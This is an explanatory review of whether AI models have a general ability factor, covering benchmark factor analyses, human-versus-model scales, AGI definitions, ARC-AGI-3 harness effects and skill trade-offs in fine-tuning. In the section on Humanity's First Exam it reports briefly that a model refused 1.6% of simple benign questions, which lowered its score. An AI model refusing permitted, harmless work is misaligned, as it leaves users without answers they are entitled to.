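AI models change much faster than people, so researchers can look for shifts in the models' general factor within a few years. In a 2026 study, Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. To follow the factor over time, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and used four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

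| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks all abilities rose together in the second period because every developer followed the same recipe of larger models and more data. Developers then began to specialise. The last fall coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer also thinks models were starting to use tools such as code interpreters for routine work, which these benchmarks do not allow.

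The first and last periods contain too few models to support any of this. Three models can differ in only two independent ways, so the first component must capture at least half the variance, whatever the tests measure. With four models, the minimum is a third. Chance usually pushes the share much higher. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first component of four unrelated tests would capture about 72% of the variance on average with three models, and about 60% with four. The observed 79% and 64% are not far above those averages.

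Krakauer also reports a large second component in the last period, with an eigenvalue of 1.88. An eigenvalue is the variance a component captures, in units where each test contributes 1. The first component captures 64% of the four units, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others, so 1.88 is too large. The reported figure seems to include a small-sample adjustment that inflates eigenvalues by a third when there are four models. Without it, the second eigenvalue is about 1.41. That is still above the conventional threshold of 1, but four models are too few to establish a second factor.

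An appendix checks the results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real correlation between benchmarks. In both middle periods, the first component was larger than in nearly all the shuffled data, but the second was not. The appendix does not test the last period because four models are too few.

That leaves the fall from 92% to 80%, which happened before reasoning models appeared. With graduate-level science added, making five benchmarks, the fall was from 92% to 77%. Each period has only seven or eight models, too few to reliably distinguish even a single correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.73. The fall may be real, but the data are also compatible with no change.

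When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component always captured more than 90%. Its share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A statistical test identified early 2024 as a turning point (p = 0.004), but Krakauer warns that the test treats overlapping sets of models as separate.

Pooling models from different years hides specialisation. Suppose two abilities are uncorrelated within each of two generations of models, but the newer generation is four standard deviations better at both. Across equal numbers of models from each generation, the abilities will correlate at 0.8.

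Krakauer's "most consequential result" is that the component itself changed direction. When DeepSeek V3 joined the five-benchmark analysis, the weights turned by 6.4 degrees, far more than in the four-benchmark version. This is weak evidence that general ability now means something different. The evidence depends mostly on one model, and the old and new weights have a cosine of 0.994, so they would rank models in almost the same order.

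### When benchmarks stop separating models

The late fall in Krakauer's data could also come from saturated benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its results no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the highest level observed. A benchmark is not saturated just because models reach the human level, since they may still differ from one another there.

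Saturation weakens correlations because the real differences between models shrink while the measurement error remains. The correlation between a benchmark and an error-free measure is multiplied by

√(variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors))

If errors on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, they hardly matter while models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Once the true scores bunch together with a standard deviation of 1 point, a correlation of 0.90 with another test falls to 0.64. An analyst might conclude that the abilities had become less related, when the benchmark had only become worse at distinguishing between models. Krakauer's growth curves level off at 94% for MMLU, and the best models were already above 90%.

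Replacing old benchmarks restores the spread in scores but breaks the comparison with earlier years and leaves gaps in the data. Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks is only 42% full, partly because recent models often lack scores on older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a shorter version of MATH. Extending Krakauer's four-benchmark series to such models would require running the old tests on them, and the results would probably not be very informative.

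### A larger test in 2026

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used newer and harder benchmarks and many more models. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where 96 configurations, each a model run at one reasoning setting, had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The correlations between benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.79. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis retained only one factor, because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data can produce.

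Nearly two years after the first reasoning models, there was little sign that the general factor had broken up. Part of it reflected release dates, which predicted about half the variance in the first factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Its share fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be large or nil. The adjusted scores still supported only one factor.

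There were hints of more than one factor. The four benchmarks that test paid professional work or tool use grouped together when Zhu extracted three factors, although the rule fixed in advance did not justify that many. When Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, a simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks slightly better. Their advantage held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore missed a little information.

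Finding out whether abilities are diverging would take several snapshots, each covering models released within a few months of one another, on tests where their scores still differ. Krakauer covered several periods but had too few models, while Zhu had enough models but data from only one date.

### What a factor leaves out about the future

Krakauer's data can be used to repeat Flynn's comparison for AI. Five benchmarks had almost identical weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, but scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH. Percentage points exaggerate the difference, because models' scores were much closer together on MMLU. Flynn measured gains against the spread within a generation, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the spread among models of the same date. By that measure, scores on the fastest-rising of the five benchmarks rose about 1.7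 times as fast as scores on the slowest. Scores on these benchmarks had so far risen far more evenly than Americans' scores on Similarities and Information.

The factor doesn't guarantee that this will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In Krakauer's second period, just before the speed-up, the four benchmarks had weights between 0.48 and 0.51. Those weights alone gave no reason to expect mathematics to pull ahead of general knowledge.

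The weights in a general factor reflect which models were ahead of others, and by how much, when the tests took place. They would have been the same if developers had been about to concentrate on law, translation or image reading. Which skills improve next depends on what developers choose to train, what their methods can improve, and whether progress in one skill carries over to others. If every developer chooses to train the same skills, the general factor may look the same afterwards even though the models have become good at different things than before.

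## Putting people and AI systems on the same scale

Each general factor described so far ranks members of a single group, such as people, athletes or AI models. Many questions about AI instead compare models with people, such as whether a model is smarter than an expert. A scale that ranks people well and ranks models well may still fail to rank them against each other.

### When a scale fits both groups

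Measurement invariance between people and AI models would mean that a person and a model with the same ability have the same expected score on every test. The ECI is based on an S-shaped curve, so each benchmark would need to have the same difficulty and slope for people and models. Because all the slopes are positive, the person or model with the higher ability would then have the higher expected score on every benchmark.

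Actual scores break this rule. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human results on AI benchmarks. Science and engineering graduates solved 98% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI. Highly educated people working outside their own field scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam on which guessing gives 25%. Many AI models have scored high on the exam and low on the puzzles. If one number measured ability, whichever had the higher number, the people or the model, should do better on both tests. No single number for each test-taker can therefore reproduce these results, however difficult each test is.

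*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal on much simpler questions. Researchers at Google wrote 315 questions that people should find easy but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly, and four people answered each. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76% correct) and best on vision (84%). The 18 AI models answered the 136 questions that survived later checks, and their accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics and algorithms down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64.

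With 19 categories, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly −0.85 to −0.26. How the researchers chose the questions is unlikely to explain the negative correlation. Picking questions that people find easier than models do reduces the variation in the difference between the two groups, which should raise the correlation. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures.

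Comparing results on one test does not require invariance. If a model answers more exam questions correctly than chemists do, it is better at that exam. Invariance matters when someone infers an ability from the exam score and then expects the model to do other things that people with that ability can do.

### The football quotient

A hypothetical "football quotient" (FQ), similar to the athletic quotient, was used in an argument from the time of GPT-4 to explain why people and AI systems differ. The FQ adds up a person's dribbling, shooting and other football skills. Two players with the same FQ might have different strengths, but the score would still help to predict who plays well, and perhaps who would do well at basketball. According to the argument, IQ is useful in the same way.

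Suppose the FQ also includes a written paper on the rules. Among adults, scores on the two parts would probably correlate, because people who play or watch football tend to learn the rules. GPT-4 would probably do very well on the paper but could not take the physical test, while a trained monkey could take only the physical test. On this view, human abilities correlate largely because nearly everyone has vision, long-term memory, language and control of a body. AI systems can lack any of these, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

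One reader replied that computing power may play the role of g in AI systems. Neurons throughout a person's brain share much the same design, and that design varies between people, which could explain why g correlates even with reaction speed. Similarly, developers have improved AI models across many fields at once by adding computing power and data, without building in each ability separately. A text-only system had already mined diamonds in the video game Minecraft by writing code.

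The reply fits the positive correlations between benchmarks, although model size explains only part of them. But even if a single cause makes some models better than others across all abilities, it does not put the models on a human scale. Suppose doubling the computing power raises every ability by the same amount. A model that starts far above people at recalling facts and far below them at counting objects will have the same gap between the two after every doubling. One general factor would explain all the differences between such models, yet each model would have a jagged profile, meaning large gaps between its strong and weak abilities when judged against human abilities.

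### People on a single axis

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the method behind the ECI to put people on the same scale as AI systems, treating groups of people as extra AI models. The groups ranged from Average Humans, mostly paid online workers, through Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts to Top Performers. The lab also included committees, whose members voted or worked together.

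When the analysis covered all 38 benchmarks, Average Humans ranked above both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts. The groups had taken different tests. Average Humans had mostly taken tests of common sense, which the method counted as difficult because AI models had scored poorly on them. Skilled Generalists had mostly taken hard science exams.

To see how much of the problem came from missing scores, the lab filled in 100% for generalists and experts wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above Average Humans, who still ranked too high. The lab attributes the remaining error to the lack of average people's scores on hard tests. More data could put the human groups in the right order, but puzzles and exams would still conflict when models are on the same axis.

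For its main results, the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. The human groups then ranked in the expected order. Skilled Generalists scored 1.54, just below Claude 3 Opus, and Domain Experts scored 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 2.81, ahead of the experts but well behind Top Performers at 4.53. People and models could be placed on a single scale because the lab had removed the tests on which their results differed most. The lab's estimate that AI passed Domain Experts in May 2025 therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests.

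### Four axes instead of one

An extension published in September 2026 restored the excluded benchmarks and gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. A test-taker with abilities θ₁ to θ₄ has an expected score of

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

where c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a₁ to a₄ are its loadings, which set how much each ability counts. On a four-option exam, c is 0.25. If the weighted abilities add up to exactly d, the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Actual scores scatter around this value, by an amount that the method estimates separately for each benchmark.

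The method still assumes invariance, because the loadings and difficulties are the same for people and models, but a person can now be ahead on one ability and behind on another. Because the method adds abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every relevant ability at once, much as people do according to process overlap theory, but the calculation did not converge.

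The data alone were too sparse to determine four abilities. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks were filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted these scores equally well, so repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes.

The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first fixed the order of the human groups, so that a Domain Expert was at least as good as a Skilled Generalist at everything, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The second, weaker assumption favored estimates in which each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, was better than the last, but the model's scores could override it. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

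| Axis | Benchmarks that best define it | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all visual puzzles | Above Average Humans, around Skilled Generalists, below experts | Reach Domain Experts by spring 2027 and Top Performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology exams, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
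| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | Reaching Skilled Generalists | Pass committees of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but no leading model had taken the tests | None |

Four axes predicted the scores much better than one. The researchers compared how much probability each version gave to scores they had held back when fitting it. On their logarithmic scale, four axes with both assumptions did about 1,000 points better than one axis, with a standard error of 33. About 890 of those points came from the extra axes alone. The rule about model families added nearly all the rest, and adding only the human ordering did not improve the predictions. Three axes did 191 points worse than four.

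This is good evidence that there is more than one ability, but weaker evidence of where people stand on each. The human data consists of 52 scores across nine groups. Top Performers have only two, from a geography test and BIG-Bench Hard. Neither this group nor Domain Experts have a score on any of the three tests that best define Fluid Intelligence. The experts' lead on that axis therefore comes largely from the rule that experts are never worse than generalists, who scored 98% on ARC-AGI.

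The groups are loosely defined. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the 40% score for Skilled Generalists comes from one computer science student who does not especially like mathematics. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%, was a Top Performer in the March version but a Domain Expert in the September one.

On the scientific axis, every model since 2023 ranked above every human group. The researchers thought this reflected breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On one of the chemistry tests, specialists with PhDs scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%, but the test covers far more material than one chemist works with.

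Four of the ten runs also placed the human groups differently. In these runs, the groups were on average 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence, with almost no change on the scientific axis. The best models would then soon pass every human group at agentic tasks, but would still be below Average Humans at visual puzzles. This solution fits the scores as well as the one from the other six runs. Getting the first solution in six of ten runs does not make it 60% likely, because where a run ends depends partly on where it starts. The agentic results are therefore compatible with AI models being either around the level of a skilled generalist or not far from that of an expert committee.

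### Two definitions of general AI

If no single scale fits both people and models, we could instead define general AI by a profile of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, based on the CHC model of human intelligence.

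| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and none in storing new memories. Users can work around such a weakness. For example, they can paste a whole project into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, instead of relying on it to remember the project from last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is.

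The total depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74 instead of 57. Adding the scores also conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. A geometric mean would fit that comparison better and give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

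They also did not find out what people would score. They describe tasks and let graders judge whether a system can do them, so different graders can reach different totals. A score of 100 represents high proficiency in all ten areas, a higher standard than a college degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) present Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, which lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test AI systems on unpublished tasks for each ability and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. They would then report where each system falls in the human distribution for that ability.

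The two lists would probably produce different profiles for the same model. Knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing make up 30% of the first list, and GPT-5 scored highest on them. DeepMind's list doesn't treat any of them as a separate ability, and it puts more emphasis on attention, metacognition and social skills. The standards also differ, and matching a typical adult is easier than matching a highly proficient one.

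Reporting a position for each ability avoids having to decide how many points of memory are worth one point of reasoning. It still requires each test to measure the same ability in people and in AI systems. The framework was only a plan when DeepMind published it. Burnell and Kelly announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps in existing evaluations, including learning and attention.

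Other researchers are trying to make the scales independent of who takes the tests. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes ADeLe, a framework with many separate scales instead of one. A follow-up project aims to anchor these scales to scores that represent the world's population.

### Whether human test categories fit language models

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that tests based on the CHC model cannot meaningfully measure language models. Reddy gave models questions on reasoning, knowledge, quantity, and reading and writing, then scored each answer twice, once by exact match with the expected answer and once by an AI judge that decided whether it contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175, which Reddy takes as proof of a "category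 error".

The evidence does not support that conclusion. Reddy describes no human test-takers, so the results only compare two ways of marking AI answers. If someone asks a model for the capital of France and it replies with a full sentence naming Paris, the exact-match method gives it zero, as it would a person who gave the same reply. An examiner could correct this fault in the marking by accepting full sentences.

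The knowledge results are also inconsistent. In Reddy's table, every model matched the expected answer exactly on all the knowledge questions, yet the judge gave the same answers only 25% to 62%. Any competent judge should accept an answer identical to the correct one. The abstract, however, reports exact-match scores "approaching zero" on knowledge tasks. A programming error seems more likely than a paradox about intelligence. In the other three areas, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.69, so the faulty knowledge results probably explain much of the low overall correlation.

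Reddy has a better argument, based on how language models work. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, while a language model has all the text in its context window available. Repeating a string of digits tests an important limit on human thinking, and people who do it well also tend to reason well. A language model could repeat the digits perfectly, but that would be no evidence of how well it reasons.

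But this is a reason to check each test, not to give up on comparison. Reddy compares using human tests on AI to testing a radar with an optician's chart. That test would be useless, because a radar isn't meant to read a chart. But a radar and a human lookout are both meant to detect ships, so we could compare the distances at which they do it, even though they work differently.

### IQ figures for AI

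The same study converts its scores to IQs, which can change greatly with the formula used. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121 by one formula and 81 by another. Reddy gives no human scores on the same questions, so nobody can check either figure.

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* derives a "Math IQ" from how few people can match an AI system. In July 2026, AI systems achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About one American in 8 million does so, a rarity that corresponds to an IQ of 177. The calculation treats everyone who never entered the competition as if they had tried and failed. It also turns one skill into a number that most people associate with general ability, and the same method would give a pocket calculator a very high IQ for arithmetic.

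Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, score systems without human norms. They place tests in an imaginary space according to their complexity and how much they differ, and a system's score is the volume that its results cover. A near-copy of an existing test should therefore add little to the score, which would address one weakness of the ECI. But they have tried the method only on simple tasks, and the score would not show how a system compares with a person.

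### Reliability on simple questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released on 24 November 2026, shows how jagged current models' abilities still are. It contains 136 groups of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools and at their highest tested reasoning effort. The main measure is a model's chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

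| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

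All five models did worse on vision, and errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. But the gap was only 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 40 for Claude Fable 5.1. On simple tasks, the best model's profile had become much less jagged.

Most failures did not come from a missing ability. Among the 12 best models, failing one question was only a weak sign that the same model would fail the other three in its group, and usually just one of the four caused trouble. The score also partly reflects caution rather than ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its main score by 4.4 points.

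The results also bear on whether computing power works like g, at least when a model uses it to think for longer. With less reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score for vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

People were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on single answers. These scores are not strictly comparable, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved, which raises the human score, and at least one earlier model had got each question wrong. They also did not test people repeatedly on the same question. If a person had a 90.8% chance on every attempt and the attempts were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone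 who understands a question will usually get it right again. But we can't tell whether the models are less reliable than people without a human score for 16 answers in a row.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the September estimates

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no stated rules or goals, so players have to explore to work out what to do. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can remember.

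| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. What a model can retain affects its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in an earlier experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. With both settings on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

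Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, separates the model from the harness more sharply than the results justify. Every score in the table belongs to a model together with its software, and the better harness reached 99.9% only with a capable model. A common harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but for comparing models with people, a harness that preserves a model's reasoning may come closer to the conditions people play under, because a person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

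*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the game levels. Marcus calls the result impressive but doubts that it proves general intelligence, and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The games have definite solutions, so the model's results on them cannot settle how well it handles open-ended tasks.

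These results make part of the September estimates out of date, because the researchers finished their analysis before GPT-6 Astra appeared. They had placed the best models at only about the level of Skilled Generalists on Fluid Intelligence. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests that best define that axis. The average human test-taker scored 60%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a competition entry built for such puzzles reached 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

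AI has therefore clearly passed average people at this kind of puzzle, which is evidence against the four runs that placed it below them. It may also have reached expert level earlier than the forecast of spring 2027, but the data contain no expert scores on these puzzles. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the abilities to infer rules and to see accurately are now diverging, although the September analysis combined them in one axis. Neither test covers the long professional tasks behind the agentic axis, where people's position was most uncertain.

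## Whether gaining one skill costs another in AI systems

A model that is better at mathematics than at reading pictures has a jagged profile, but this does not show that gaining mathematical skill made its vision worse. Claudiness is not evidence of a trade-off for the same reason. Positive correlations do not rule out a trade-off either, since athletes' skills can be positively correlated even when there are real trade-offs between them. To find out whether improving one skill weakens another, researchers have to change a model and test both skills before and after.

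Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call any loss of older skills "forgetting".

### How much narrow training erases

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They made dozens of versions with different training settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Among versions that were equally good at the new task, those trained with supervised learning had lost much more performance on those benchmarks than those trained with reinforcement learning. The gap was widest for mathematics.

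Under both methods, forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. The measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the new model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. A curve based on this number accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with images.

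The image experiment helps explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues took a network that could already classify pictures of digits and clothing and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded whichever correct labels the network already tended to give, while supervised training imposed an arbitrary choice among them. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning. Much of the forgetting in ordinary supervised training therefore came from changes that the new skill did not require.

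*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training causes more forgetting. But Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, showed that the gap depends heavily on the training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. In one comparison, a model given gentler supervised training scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, about one question on a 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more on older skills. Gentler settings also removed almost all the forgetting in the worst case that the 2026 paper took from *Retaining by Doing*.

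The table shows their results for supervised training of a model with 7 billion parameters. All figures are in percentage points, and the loss is averaged over nine older skills.

| New task | Rule for choosing the settings | Gain on new task | Loss on older skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Highest gain | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Chemistry | Highest gain minus loss | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Tool use | Either rule | 28.5 | 2.7 |
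| US bar exam | Either rule | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | Highest gain with a loss of at most 2 | 7.3 | 2 or less |

Most of the loss from learning chemistry was avoidable. The bar exam, a licensing test for lawyers, involved a real trade-off under supervised training, but self-distillation reduced it. In this method, a model practises on its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. When a loss of 3 points was allowed, self-distillation raised the bar exam score by 18.5 points, while supervised training still raised it by only 7.3.

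The losses also differ from those of an athlete, who may run more slowly after putting on muscle but throw further. In the chemistry experiments, most of the older skills declined together, so closely that testing three of the nine led to the same settings as testing all nine. Most of the decline was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores fell much less. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the model had lost knowledge or only the ability to express it. Either way, the pattern looks more like general damage than trading one ability for another.

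### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also erase skills, even when the set of training problems stays the same. The model learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. As the model improves, it learns from different problems, and training may stop reinforcing the skills it learned earlier.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of training order on forgetting. They saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training of two fresh copies of the model, one in the original order and the other in random order. They measured forgetting on each test problem as the drop from the best earlier success rate to the final one. In one programming experiment, the copy trained in the original order lost an average of 12.4 points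 and finished at 53.2%, while the copy trained in random order lost 4.3 points and finished at 57.0%. The original order caused more forgetting in all six experiments. Since both copies learned from identical examples, the extra loss cannot have come from a conflict between the skills. Mixing earlier successes back into the training, a technique called replay, also reduced forgetting.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. A short refresher in mathematics brought the score back to 66.0, with limited changes to the other skills. If the later skills had needed the capacity that mathematics had used, restoring mathematics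 should have weakened those skills more.

The loss in mathematics came partly from a small share of the changes made during later training on question answering. The neurons that changed most during mathematics training were largely different from those that changed most during question-answering training, but the model used many of the same neurons for both skills when answering. When Ding and colleagues reversed a selected 9.8% of the later changes, the model regained 57% of its lost accuracy in mathematics, with little effect on question answering.

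### Reasoning and following instructions

A possible trade-off between reasoning and following instructions has more practical importance. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested models on 420 mathematics problems with extra instructions, such as a required language or format. Before reasoning training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 followed every instruction in 16.0% of the problems. After supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, it did so in 7.6%, while its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 32.8%.

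The reward used in training accounts for part of the loss in instruction-following. Reinforcement learning alone raised the mathematics score to 28.4% and lowered instruction-following to 10.5%. Adding a small reward for correct formatting brought instruction-following back up to 14.5% but lowered the mathematics score to 24.8%. The extra reward made little difference in models already specialised in mathematics.

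Long reasoning may make models worse at following instructions, because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. In another experiment, a small model followed every instruction in 19.0% of problems when its training limited responses to about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and in 14.3% when the limit was 8,000. Its mathematics score was 28.7% with the shorter limit and 39.8% with the longer one. The difference in instruction-following is 20 problems out of 420, so chance could explain it.

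Other experiments found no such loss. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning had a negligible effect on instruction-following in several models, although these had already learned to reason. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly raised scores on two instruction-following tests, from 79.5 to 80.6 and from 38.4 to 40.1. That model had first learned from 14 million examples, nearly a third of them chat, so its ability to follow instructions was probably more robust than that of the version of Qwen2.5 that followed every instruction in only 16% of problems.

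Developers can also train reasoning and instruction following together. *ImpRIF* (2026) rewards reasoning about complicated instructions. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains a model on lightly edited reasoning, which largely preserved its other abilities. Training it to imitate complete answers from GPT-5 did more harm, as expected from the results on KL divergence. Reasoning training can weaken instruction following, but these results don't suggest that it has to.

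### When one skill improves another

Training on one task often improves others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on one subject at a time. Training on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars raised its score on a mathematics test by 24.2 points, nearly as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics itself. The puzzles contain no algebra, so they probably helped the model use mathematics it already knew. Yang and colleagues explain the result the same way. Mathematics training helped much less with logic, raising the logic score by 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from logic training.

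The order of training can decide whether two subjects help or harm each other.

| Training | Mathematics score | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| That subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

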